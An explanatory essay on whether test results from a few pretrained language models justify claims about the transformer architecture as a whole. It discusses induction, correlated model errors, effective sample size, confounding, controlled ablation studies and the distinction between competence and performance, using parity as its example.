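# Do findings about one transformer architecture generalise to others? Induction from tests on a few neural networks

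## What does a claim about "transformers" cover?

A transformer is a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, and most large language models follow some form of it. Researchers learn what the design can do mainly by setting a few finished models a task and recording their scores. They often then report the result as a fact about transformers in general, although they tested only a handful. This move from tested cases to untested ones is induction, and it needs more justification when the claim is wider.

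Suppose a researcher gives a language model long strings of ones and zeros and asks whether the number of ones is odd. The model does no better than a coin. The researcher could report this invented finding in at least five ways:

1. This checkpoint fails. (A checkpoint is the saved state of one network at one moment of its training.)
2. This family fails, meaning the same developer's smaller and larger versions too.
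3. Models trained this way fail, whoever trains them.
4. Transformers fail.
5. Neural networks fail.

Each line covers everything in the line above it and much more. The experiment establishes line 1, and a few more runs on other sizes would support line 2, but the published conclusion tends to be line 4. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, want general statements but run their experiments on particular models. Someone who finds a circuit (a set of components that together do an identifiable job) in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, still has to work out which other language models have it and what grounds there are for expecting it in them.

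Some papers word their results narrowly. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) compares attention with recurrent layers in very small bilingual models. One of its variants borrows a layer type from Kimi Linear, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but keeps a different output gate, so the paper states that the variant is not a reproduction of Kimi Linear.

The wording of line 4 is also ambiguous. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three, and "transformers fail at this" can be true even if one transformer succeeds, as long as the speaker meant most of them. A single success would make "no transformer can do this" false. Readers easily mistake the looser claim about transformers for this stricter one, which covers every transformer and means that they are unable to do the task, not just that they fail at it.

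*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts some of the history behind line 5. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what particular early networks could and could not represent, and their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. The survey also lists transfer beyond transformers among the open problems of interpretability.

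### How a transformer works

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example on the teaching page *LLM Architecture Survey* (2026), the text "The cat sat on" becomes four tokens, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each number with a vector of 768 values and passes the four vectors through a stack of layers.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. From each token's vector it computes three others: a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j give a score, and the layer turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one. Its output at position i is the average of the values under those weights:

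output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. At "sat" the layer might put 0.2 on "The", 0.7 on "cat" and 0.1 on "sat", so that the output is mostly the value vector of "cat". The network computes these attention weights afresh for every text, whereas "the weights" usually means the parameters, which are learned in training and stay fixed afterwards.

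A layer computes several such averages in parallel, one per head. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. The number of layers, called the network's depth, limits how many sequential steps of computation the network can perform before it produces a token.

Models that generate text add a causal mask, which restricts the sums above to positions up to i, so no token's vector can draw on later tokens. The vector at the last position yields a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again.

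Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the result of a single attention layer, because the weighted average doesn't depend on their order. Transformers therefore usually include a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. The 2017 design added a position-dependent vector to each token. Many current models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position (rotary encoding, or RoPE), which makes the scores depend on the distance between tokens. Others omit positional encoding from some layers because the causal mask already provides some information about order. For example, the third token averages over three positions and the fourth over four.

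### What varies from one transformer to the next

The 2017 network had an encoder, which processed the source text without a causal mask, and a decoder, which generated the output with one. BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses only the encoder, while most chat models use only the decoder.

Attention comes in many forms. In the original transformer, every head has its own keys and values, which the computer must store for each earlier token. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed vector and rebuilds the keys and values from it. Sliding-window layers average over recent tokens only, and sparse attention first selects a limited number of positions, then averages over those.

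The feed-forward block varies too. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* explains that a mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block with several. A small router picks a few of them for each token. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 256 such experts and uses 8 per token plus one that is always on, according to TrustList's directory entry *Ergo*.

Linear attention is a bigger departure. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the computation, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaces most of its ordinary attention with a linear version the company calls Kimi Delta Attention. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head keeps one 128-by-128 matrix and updates it token by token. The matrix stays the same size however long the text grows.

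Recurrent networks, the usual choice for text before 2017, carry a fixed-size state from token to token and have no other access to earlier tokens, whereas an attention layer can go back to any stored token. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks whose state update is linear in the old state, which lets the computer process a whole training text in parallel. Linear-attention layers resemble recurrent ones in that they too have access to earlier tokens only through their state.

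Two networks with identical layers can also differ in their training task. Most language models learn to predict the next token. A masked-diffusion model learns to restore tokens hidden at random throughout the text. It generates text by filling in a hidden passage over several rounds, normally without a causal mask.

### The class in late 2026

In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Sebastian Raschka counts the attention types on 138 model cards from his gallery of published designs. Of these models, 96 use grouped-query attention and 36 use latent attention. Twenty-three combine attention with linear-attention or similar layers, and nine contain Mamba or related recurrent layers. Only four, including GPT-2, rely mainly on the classic multi-head attention of 2017. One model, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. The shares are rough because the categories overlap and the gallery is one person's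 selection. Still, an experiment on GPT-2 examines a form of attention that few developers now release.

The fact sheets of Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, together with the same count, give an idea of the spread among models released between September and December 2026:

| Model | Layers that move information between tokens | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 linear-attention, 24 sparse-attention | No positional encoding |
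| Mistral Large 4 | 72 latent-attention, with sparse selection | Every fourth layer lacks positional encoding |
| Amazon Ergo | Grouped-query attention, partly in sliding windows | Mixture of experts |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 latent-attention, with sparse selection | Runs 28 of its layers twice per token |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 40, nearly all with compressed sparse attention | Separate encoder and decoder, both causal |
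| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 40 Mamba-2, 8 grouped-query attention | No positional encoding in the attention layers |

The term "transformer" is not used consistently. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's model of that year as a mixture-of-experts transformer. Its successor, K3, has 69 linear-attention layers out of 93, according to Kimi's model card, which gives the architecture simply as "Mixture-of-Experts". NVIDIA (2026) hosts K3 and lists its architecture type as "Transformer". Yet the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* calls the company's own model, which Raschka reports has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers, a "hybrid Mamba-Attention architecture". About three-quarters of K3's sequence layers are recurrent, compared with four-fifths of Nemotron's, and that difference is too small to explain the different labels.

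This matters for line 4, because a property that comes from ordinary attention or positional encoding may not hold for K3. K3 has no positional encoding, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the model's recurrent layers carry information about word order.

Models of similar design can also perform very differently. Raschka counts Ergo and Beam, a model from the company Reflection, in the same two attention categories. Amazon (2026) reports 46.2% for Ergo and 4.5% for Beam on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Ergo has about twice as many parameters, and the two companies trained their models separately, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. But someone who tested only Beam and then generalised to "models with grouped-query attention and sliding windows" would have been badly wrong about Ergo.

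### What one test is a test of

Trott writes m_{A,θ,D} for a model instance, which is what an experiment tests. It is a system with an architecture A, initial parameters θ and a training dataset D. (Elsewhere, θ often stands for the trained parameters.) Changing any of the three gives a different instance, which may or may not behave like the first.

A model's "training recipe" is the full set of choices behind it: the architecture, data, training objective, length of training, and random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed are about as similar as two separate training runs can be. Pythia, a family of research models, has nine publicly available seeds for each of four small sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and Trott used all of them.

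Developers do not train a large model nine times with different seeds, because each run is so expensive. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral, a company in Paris, trained its Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. Training it again with a second seed would cost about as much. Most researchers could not pay for even one such run, so they work with pretrained models, which somebody else has already trained on broad data.

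Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Kimi K2's pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2* describes several later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For instance, Nous Research's Arete is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so a study that includes both has tested two models from the same pretraining run.

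Even a model's name does not always pick out one instance. Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October 2026 and released the weights at the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training in between raised its coding and cyber-defence scores. A failure recorded during the preview is therefore a fact about the earlier checkpoint. The notation's single A also does not describe Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters come partly from training under one architecture and partly from training under another. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot made it by replacing 24 of K3's 93 layers with sparse attention and then continuing to train the model.

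An outsider can know a good deal about A and D for Nemotron 3 Ultra, since NVIDIA released training data and the recipe along with the weights. Mistral released the weights of its previous flagship, Large 3, but the European Open Source AI Index found no information on its pretraining data and no training code, so an outsider can inspect its A but not its D. Published figures for open models can also disagree. Franzen reports 49 billion active parameters per token for Large 4, while Raschka reports 52 billion.

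Closed laboratories publish little about their designs. Amazon states that its closed Nova models are transformers, but as of March 2026 it had not disclosed their size, width, or number of layers or attention heads, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* records that Amazon named only broad kinds of data source: licensed, proprietary, open-source and public. A tester can still measure what such a model does. But generalising from those measurements to "transformers" relies on the developer's word that the model is one, and K3 shows that the label covers a wide range of designs.

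### The problem of induction

However many transformers have failed at a task, it is logically possible that the next one will succeed. David Hume made this general point about induction in the eighteenth century, and added that the past success of such reasoning cannot justify it, because relying on past success is the same kind of reasoning. Scientists generalise without an answer to Hume, but they need some reason to think that the cases they observed resemble the ones they did not. A biologist who dissects five frogs has a reason to generalise to other frogs, because frogs share ancestors and most of their anatomy. GPT-2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both called transformers and share some components, and whether that is enough depends on the claim. Other fields usually address this problem with a sample that represents the population, but Trott finds no clear principles yet for what a representative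 sample of language models would be.

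## How much can a handful of pretrained models show about an architecture?

Researchers have no complete list of language models from which to draw a random sample, so they test the ones they can download or rent. They seldom state which population those models should represent. It might be the models people use today, or every model anyone has trained so far. The word "transformers" suggests a much larger population of every network that some training recipe could produce from the transformer design, which nobody can sample from because most of those networks will never exist.

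Trott sees a parallel in cognitive science, which has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Psychologists can recruit people from elsewhere, but researchers can test a trillion-parameter model of an unpopular design only if a company has paid to build one.

The public models are also a skewed selection. Developers release the runs that went well, and an abandoned idea usually leaves no model to test. Testers favour models small enough to run or cheap enough to rent. If a rare transformer variant could solve parity (telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones), this kind of sample could easily miss it.

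### Models as relatives

Public models also provide fewer independent pieces of evidence than there are models, because many have a common origin. Some start from another model's weights. Others come from different companies but share web data, published recipes or code.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics to measure how closely models are related. Geneticists compare populations by how often they carry the same variants of the same genes. In PhyloLM, the opening of a text plays the part of a gene and a model's continuation plays the part of the variant. The team cut off 128 lines of mathematical text after a few words, sampled 32 continuations of each from every model, and compared the first four characters. The similarity of two models is

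S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

Here P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of opening g that begin with a, and each sum runs over all openings and continuations. S is 1 if the two models continue every opening with the same frequencies, and 0 if they never continue an opening the same way. The distance between them is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns a table of these distances into a family tree.

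The algorithm produced the correct tree for five fine-tuned models of the Mistral family, whose history their developers had published. When the openings came from computer code, though, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. Yax and colleagues then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and most of them grouped by family. The exceptions included OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from three different developers but were mixed together. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a tester who picked them to represent different developers would still be testing models with much the same data.

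The distances also predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores when the team predicted each family's scores without using any of that family's scores. So a researcher with results for some models can partly predict the result for the next one, and testing it gives less new information than an independent observation would.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models and 12,032 questions from one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random picking is a low standard, since some wrong answers seem plausible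 to almost anyone. But that can't easily explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two.

In the same study, two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard, and two models from the same company did so 6.6 points more often. Architecture therefore predicted shared errors only slightly better than the developer did. Accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which is a problem for anyone who tests only the best models of the day.

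All 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) missed the same 160 questions in *MMLU-Pro*, a benchmark of over 12,000. If the models had guessed among the wrong options, about 23% of them should have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each question. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. When every model chooses the same "wrong" answer, the answer key might sometimes be mistaken, which is another reason not to read a shared failure as a limit of the architecture.

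### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have a formula for observations that resemble each other. If n observations have an average pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth about as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The formula also has a ceiling of 1/ρ, so no number of further models with the same correlation could raise the total above about 2.6.

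Choosing models from more companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between two from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. People make correlated errors too, since some questions are harder or more ambiguous than others. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as roughly four to six independent ones.

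Suppose ten transformers all fail at parity. If they are independent draws from a population in which a share p of models succeeds, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. This is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten failures out of ten therefore do not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a population in which a quarter of the models succeed.

If the ten results have a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.56 models, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/1.56), about 85%. Even a correlation of 0.4, close to the one Kohli measured, gives a bound of about 75%.

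These bounds are approximations. Kish's formula describes the precision of an average, and using its result as an exponent is a shortcut. More fundamentally, Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, suppose that with probability 0.6 all ten transformers share the same result, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The pairwise correlation is 0.6, and the bound is about 92%. Now suppose instead that the ten share a success rate that varies from one group of ten to the next, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for unknown proportions). With the same correlation of 0.6, the bound is about 82%.

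Chen also measured the gap in real models. All 67 models in a collection from 21 providers failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that pairwise figures underestimate joint failure. The test format also matters, because when Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the share that every model failed rose to 12.7%.

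The parity example also assumes a correlation that can't be checked against the ten results. If every model fails, there is no variation from which to estimate it. Kohli and Chen could measure correlations because they had many questions and a fixed set of models. The parity example instead depends on how strongly results on a single task are correlated across models drawn from a population.

These bounds all concern a share of existing models, not what the architecture can do. How strongly repeated failure suggests that a task is impossible for the architecture depends on what else the testers know, such as whether anyone has tried to train a model for that task.

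### Comparing with what?

A sample of transformers leaves out half of the comparison that a claim about architecture needs. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make this precise. They treat questions about trained models as questions about cause and effect, much as a medical trial does. Their basic quantity is the recipe-specific treatment effect:

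τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is a training recipe, *a* is a change to it (the "treatment"), and *y* is an outcome, such as a test score. The outcome is *y*(*a*) with the change and *y*(∅) without it. E is the average over the remaining random variation. For the parity claim, the treatment could be replacing the attention layers with recurrent ones while keeping everything else, including the data, the same. The outcome would be accuracy on long strings.

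Tests on ten pretrained transformers, each trained with a different recipe, don't show how another architecture would perform with the same training. If the transformers fail a test, it's quite possible that recurrent networks trained the same way would fail too. In that case the failure would be real, but attention would not explain it.

The easiest way to fill the gap is to find recurrent models that are already trained and compare their scores. König and colleagues call this the observational approach. Its main weakness is confounding, which means that something else influences both the choice of architecture and the score. Their chief example is release date. Newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score, and they often have newer architectures. But developers have also changed their training data over the same years, and there is a range of evidence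 that they increasingly choose it to resemble benchmark tasks. An architecture that became popular in 2025 will therefore look better than one from 2021 even if it contributes nothing to the score.

The comparison would be sound if models with and without attention did not differ systematically in any other way that affects the outcome. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and data on existing models cannot show whether it holds. The comparison also requires models of both kinds, which is a serious obstacle here because Raschka's gallery contains just one model without self-attention.

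Selection can also bias comparisons between models. Some laboratories test many variants privately and publish the best score, which makes their design choices look better than those of a laboratory that tested one. Researchers can correct for a known confounder only if they can observe it, and developers often keep their data secret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead fine-tuned all the models they were comparing on data relevant to the task, so that each had trained on some. König and colleagues point out that the comparison then measures how easily a model adapts rather than what it gained from pretraining.

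König and colleagues sort such problems into four kinds of validity, which they take from the social sciences. The right-hand column applies them to the parity claim:

| Validity | What it asks | How a claim about attention and parity could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given a small and noisy sample? | Two models of each design are too few |
| Internal | Does the difference reflect a genuine causal effect? | The recurrent models also had newer data |
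| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | The tested models were small and the claim is about large ones |
| Construct | Do the treatment and the outcome match the question? | The models computed parity but gave the answer in a format the test rejected |

Improving one of the four kinds of validity can weaken another. Pooling many model families gives a larger sample, which helps statistical validity. But a change to the architecture may help under one training recipe and hurt under another. The pooled average may then be wrong for every particular recipe, which weakens external validity.

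### Closed models

Much published testing uses commercial systems such as ChatGPT, which accept and return text but hide what happens in between. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that such closed models, in their current form, are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains language models.

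The models being studied keep changing. In 2023, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the tests on them.

Another objection is that the network is only one component of the product. A hidden prompt, a filter, a web search or a calculator may sit between the user and the network, and any of them could cause a failure or a success. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. It seems to be their most damaging objection for claims about architecture, because those claims are about the network alone.

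Developers of closed systems also withhold information, most importantly the probabilities that the network assigns to possible continuations. To test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, researchers prefer to compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. If they can see only the model's text output, they have to ask it which sentence is correct, and that also tests how well it answers questions about language.

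Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models as existence proofs, because one good performance shows that some system can do the task, whatever happens to that system later. A product that solved parity would refute the claim that no AI system can do so, but it would refute the claim that no transformer can only if the transformer had done the work itself, without running a short program to count the ones. A failure is even weaker evidence, since it might come from the hidden prompt.

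Open weights remove several of these difficulties. A researcher can keep a fixed copy, run the network without the surrounding product and read off its probabilities. But the training data, which König and colleagues identify as a confounder, often remains secret. A few families, including Pythia and OLMo, come with their data and training code.

### Training the architectures from scratch

Researchers can remove confounding by training the competing architectures themselves, on the same data and with the same settings. Any consistent difference in the results then comes from the architecture, or at least from how it interacts with those settings.

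In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, transformers and networks with an added memory on formal tasks such as parity, then tested them on strings longer than those in training. The tasks came from each level of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite memory, context-free ones need a stack, and context-sensitive ones need a tape whose length is limited by the input. Above the regular level, only networks with an added memory such as a stack or tape generalised well. Because every architecture was trained on the same tasks, this is far better evidence about architecture than scores from unrelated language models. However, each network learned a single formal task from scratch, so the results may not apply to a language model trained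 on trillions of words.

An earlier experiment tested generality among variants of the transformer itself. By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the 2017 design, but few had caught on. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented many of them in a single codebase at Google. Their baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer with 223 million parameters. They changed one thing at a time, apart from also changing the optimiser for a few variants, and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant where they could. They trained each version on the same web text and then on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. In separate runs, they trained models to translate English into German.

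Most of the modifications did not help. Most of those that did either were small changes, such as a different activation function in the feed-forward block, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. Effects also depended on the task. A variant called transparent attention scored 54.3 on the language-understanding benchmark, far below the baseline's 71.7, but it slightly beat the baseline at translation, so a test on translation alone would have made it look like an improvement.

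Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for their result. One was that their codebase was unusual, but Google researchers had already used it for state-of-the-art models. Another was that their tasks were unsuitable, but these covered most common uses at the time. A third was that they had made programming mistakes, so they wrote to the inventors of twelve techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

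The remaining rival explanation was that each modification needed its own settings. To check, the team tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, a loss of 2.40 (lower is better). The better of the two reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Because the team ran this check on only one variant, unsuitable settings may still have held back others. The team concluded that a fifth explanation was plausible: modifications to the transformer often do not carry over to other implementations and applications.

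Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 modifications, nearly all newer. They used a decoder-only baseline of 1.2 billion parameters, trained every version on about 23 billion tokens, and measured accuracy on twelve benchmarks. They also trained the baseline with three random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%, so they required stronger evidence for each comparison.

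Only two improvements passed. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 percentage points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation steps, gained 0.7. When the team moved to 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of the three seeds.

The study also shows that a convenient measure can mislead. One version replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid function, so that the attention weights no longer had to add up to one. Its final prediction loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy on the benchmarks was 16 points lower. Loss was what König and colleagues call a proxy outcome, and it was a poor one for this change.

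Some of the findings in these experiments did generalise. All seven of the promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline there, and both of the clear failures that finished were still clear failures. The ranking of the modifications changed a good deal, but it means little with only one run per version at the larger size. Two of the changes that helped in 2021, the SwiGLU activation and RMS normalisation, are now part of the standard decoder that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline. Narang and colleagues had identified both as improvements in a controlled comparison, using an encoder-decoder a fraction of the size.

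### The price in scale

Controlled experiments are affordable only because the models are small. Each of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs at Tencent took about 16 hours on eight chips, or about 130 chip-hours. Mistral trained Large 4 for two months on 4,000 chips, or nearly six million chip-hours. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but the compute used for one large model could train tens of thousands of the small ones.

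König and colleagues call small models proxy models. Experiments with them can have excellent internal and statistical validity, since the researcher controls the training recipe and can train as many models as needed. Their weak point is external validity, because the effect may change with model size. Only a larger run can show whether the trend continues.

Small training runs can sometimes predict how a much larger model will perform. DeepSeek's researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. Such predictions work best for prediction loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. They have a mixed record for benchmark scores, and they can fail when the training data or other parts of the training setup change. If an ability appears only above a certain size, experiments on smaller models will miss it. If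 parity were such an ability, a small transformer's failure at it would be a poor guide to how a large one would do.

Zhao and colleagues restrict their claims to models of 1.2 to 3 billion parameters trained with one shared recipe. One modification, HyperConnections, did badly in their tests, but its inventors reported positive results at what Zhao and colleagues say was 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they could reproduce only part of its design. A shared recipe handicaps any design that needs different settings, but if each design is tuned individually, the comparison is no longer only between architectures.

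Researchers therefore have to choose between large models with uncontrolled differences and much smaller controlled models. König and colleagues recommend using several strategies in parallel where possible. If small controlled runs and large public models support the same conclusion, it is safer, because their weaknesses differ.

### Which fact makes architecture the relevant kind?

The philosopher of science John Norton has an account of induction that suits this situation. His 2003 paper "A Material Theory of Induction" argues that some fact about the subject matter justifies an inductive inference, and that no universal rule tells us when to generalise.

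Norton's best-known example compares two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Only the first is a good inference, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures. One careful measurement is almost enough for bismuth, but we would learn little about wax in general from a hundred samples from the same candle factory.

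Critics object that the facts that license an induction need inductive support themselves, so Hume's problem returns. Even so, the theory is useful in practice, because it directs a tester to look for a fact that connects the architecture with the failure. Some properties may be the same across transformers, as melting point is across samples of bismuth, while others may vary between models, as melting point does between waxes. The number of models tested does not determine which kind of property a failure is.

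The ten transformers might fail at parity for several reasons, each of which supports a different generalisation. Their tokenisers may merge runs of digits, so that "0110" reaches the network as one unit and the individual digits are hidden. The generalisation should then be about models with such tokenisers, including recurrent networks but excluding transformers that process one character at a time. Web text may contain too few examples of the task, in which case the generalisation should be about models trained on web text, whatever their architecture. Or a fixed number of attention layers may be unable to carry out the necessary computation on long strings. Only in this last case should the generalisation be about architecture, and the best support for it would be a mathematical proof. Evidence that training regularly builds the same faulty circuit in transformers would be weaker support.

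Training one transformer on individual digits, with plenty of examples, would separate these explanations in a way that testing ten more models with the same tokeniser and similar web data would not.

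## If every model tested fails, is the task impossible for the architecture?

Ten failed tests are a long way from showing that no transformer can compute parity. To see what is missing, it helps to split the opposite claim, that transformers can do the task, into four:

1. The task is expressible: some setting of a transformer's weights would solve it.
2. The task is learnable: a practicable training run reaches such weights.
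3. A given model has acquired the ability: its own weights would solve the task.
4. The model displayed the ability: it solved the task in the test.

Each claim implies the ones above it. If a model really solved the task, then it had weights that solve it, a training run produced those weights, and so such weights exist. The reverse implications don't hold. A failed test contradicts only the claim that the model displayed the ability, whereas calling the task impossible for the architecture means that no such weights exist.

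### The argument from failure to impossibility

Inferring from the failures that the task is impossible requires a separate assumption for each step from one claim in the list to the next.

| Step | Assumption | How it could be false for parity |
|---|---|---|
| The models did not display the ability, so they have not acquired it | A model with the ability would have passed this test | The prompt demands an immediate "odd" or "even", and the model needs to write out a running count first |
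| The models have not acquired it, so training cannot teach it | If training could teach it, at least one of these models would have learned it | Nobody trained these models on the task |
| Training cannot teach it, so no weights solve it | If such weights existed, training would find them | The weights exist, but training, which adjusts weights in small steps, almost never reaches them |

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject an assumption. For pretrained models, the easiest assumption to reject is that training would have taught them the task if their architecture could perform it, because their developers chose the data for other purposes. Failure by a model trained on the task would be stronger evidence that the architecture can't perform it.

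Even if training cannot teach a model the task, some weights might still solve it, and no amount of testing can rule that out. A mathematical proof can avoid all three steps because it is about the possible weights themselves. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know what next year's models will do, since nobody can use weights that no training run reaches. But which weights training can reach in practice depends on current methods and budgets, and both change.

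### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long been wary of concluding that someone cannot do something because they did not do it. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim".

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines should distinguish performance from competence. For example, babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead measured where infants looked, the infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface.

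*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in language models. It involves a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong ones.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define "auxiliary oversight" as the tendency to assume that a model's failure on a test of some competence always means that the model lacks it. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, which affects the score but is not part of the competence. They count the assumption as a bias because psychologists routinely allow for such factors in people. For example, a nervous student can fail an exam on material the student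 knows.

A related bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", is to hold machines to a standard that humans do not meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding near-perfect grammar scores from a network while ignoring people's grammatical slips.

"What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?", by Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, proposes a definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", though it isn't easy to define trying for a network. Under this definition, if a model gives a short summary when the tester wanted a full answer, the failure is only weak evidence that it couldn't have given the full answer. And because success has to be reliable, one lucky answer doesn't amount to a capability.

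### One success against many failures

Tests can't prove that no transformer can compute parity, however many models fail, but one model that computes it is enough to disprove the claim. A good score can also mislead, though, and it disproves the claim only if the model really computes parity.

Random guessing gets half of all parity questions right on average. A network could also memorise the answers, because there are only 2,046 strings of one to ten binary digits, few enough for even a small network to store. Or it could exploit a chance pattern in the test. If most of the strings with odd parity happened to end in 1, a network that used only the last digit would score well.

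Whether such a success refutes a claim of impossibility depends on how the claim is worded. A network that has memorised all 2,046 answers refutes the claim that no transformer can give the parity of strings up to ten digits long. It doesn't show whether a transformer can do so for strings of any length, and no finite test could, since the network might fail on a string longer than those tested. Testing alone therefore cannot prove that a task without a size limit is possible or impossible for an architecture.

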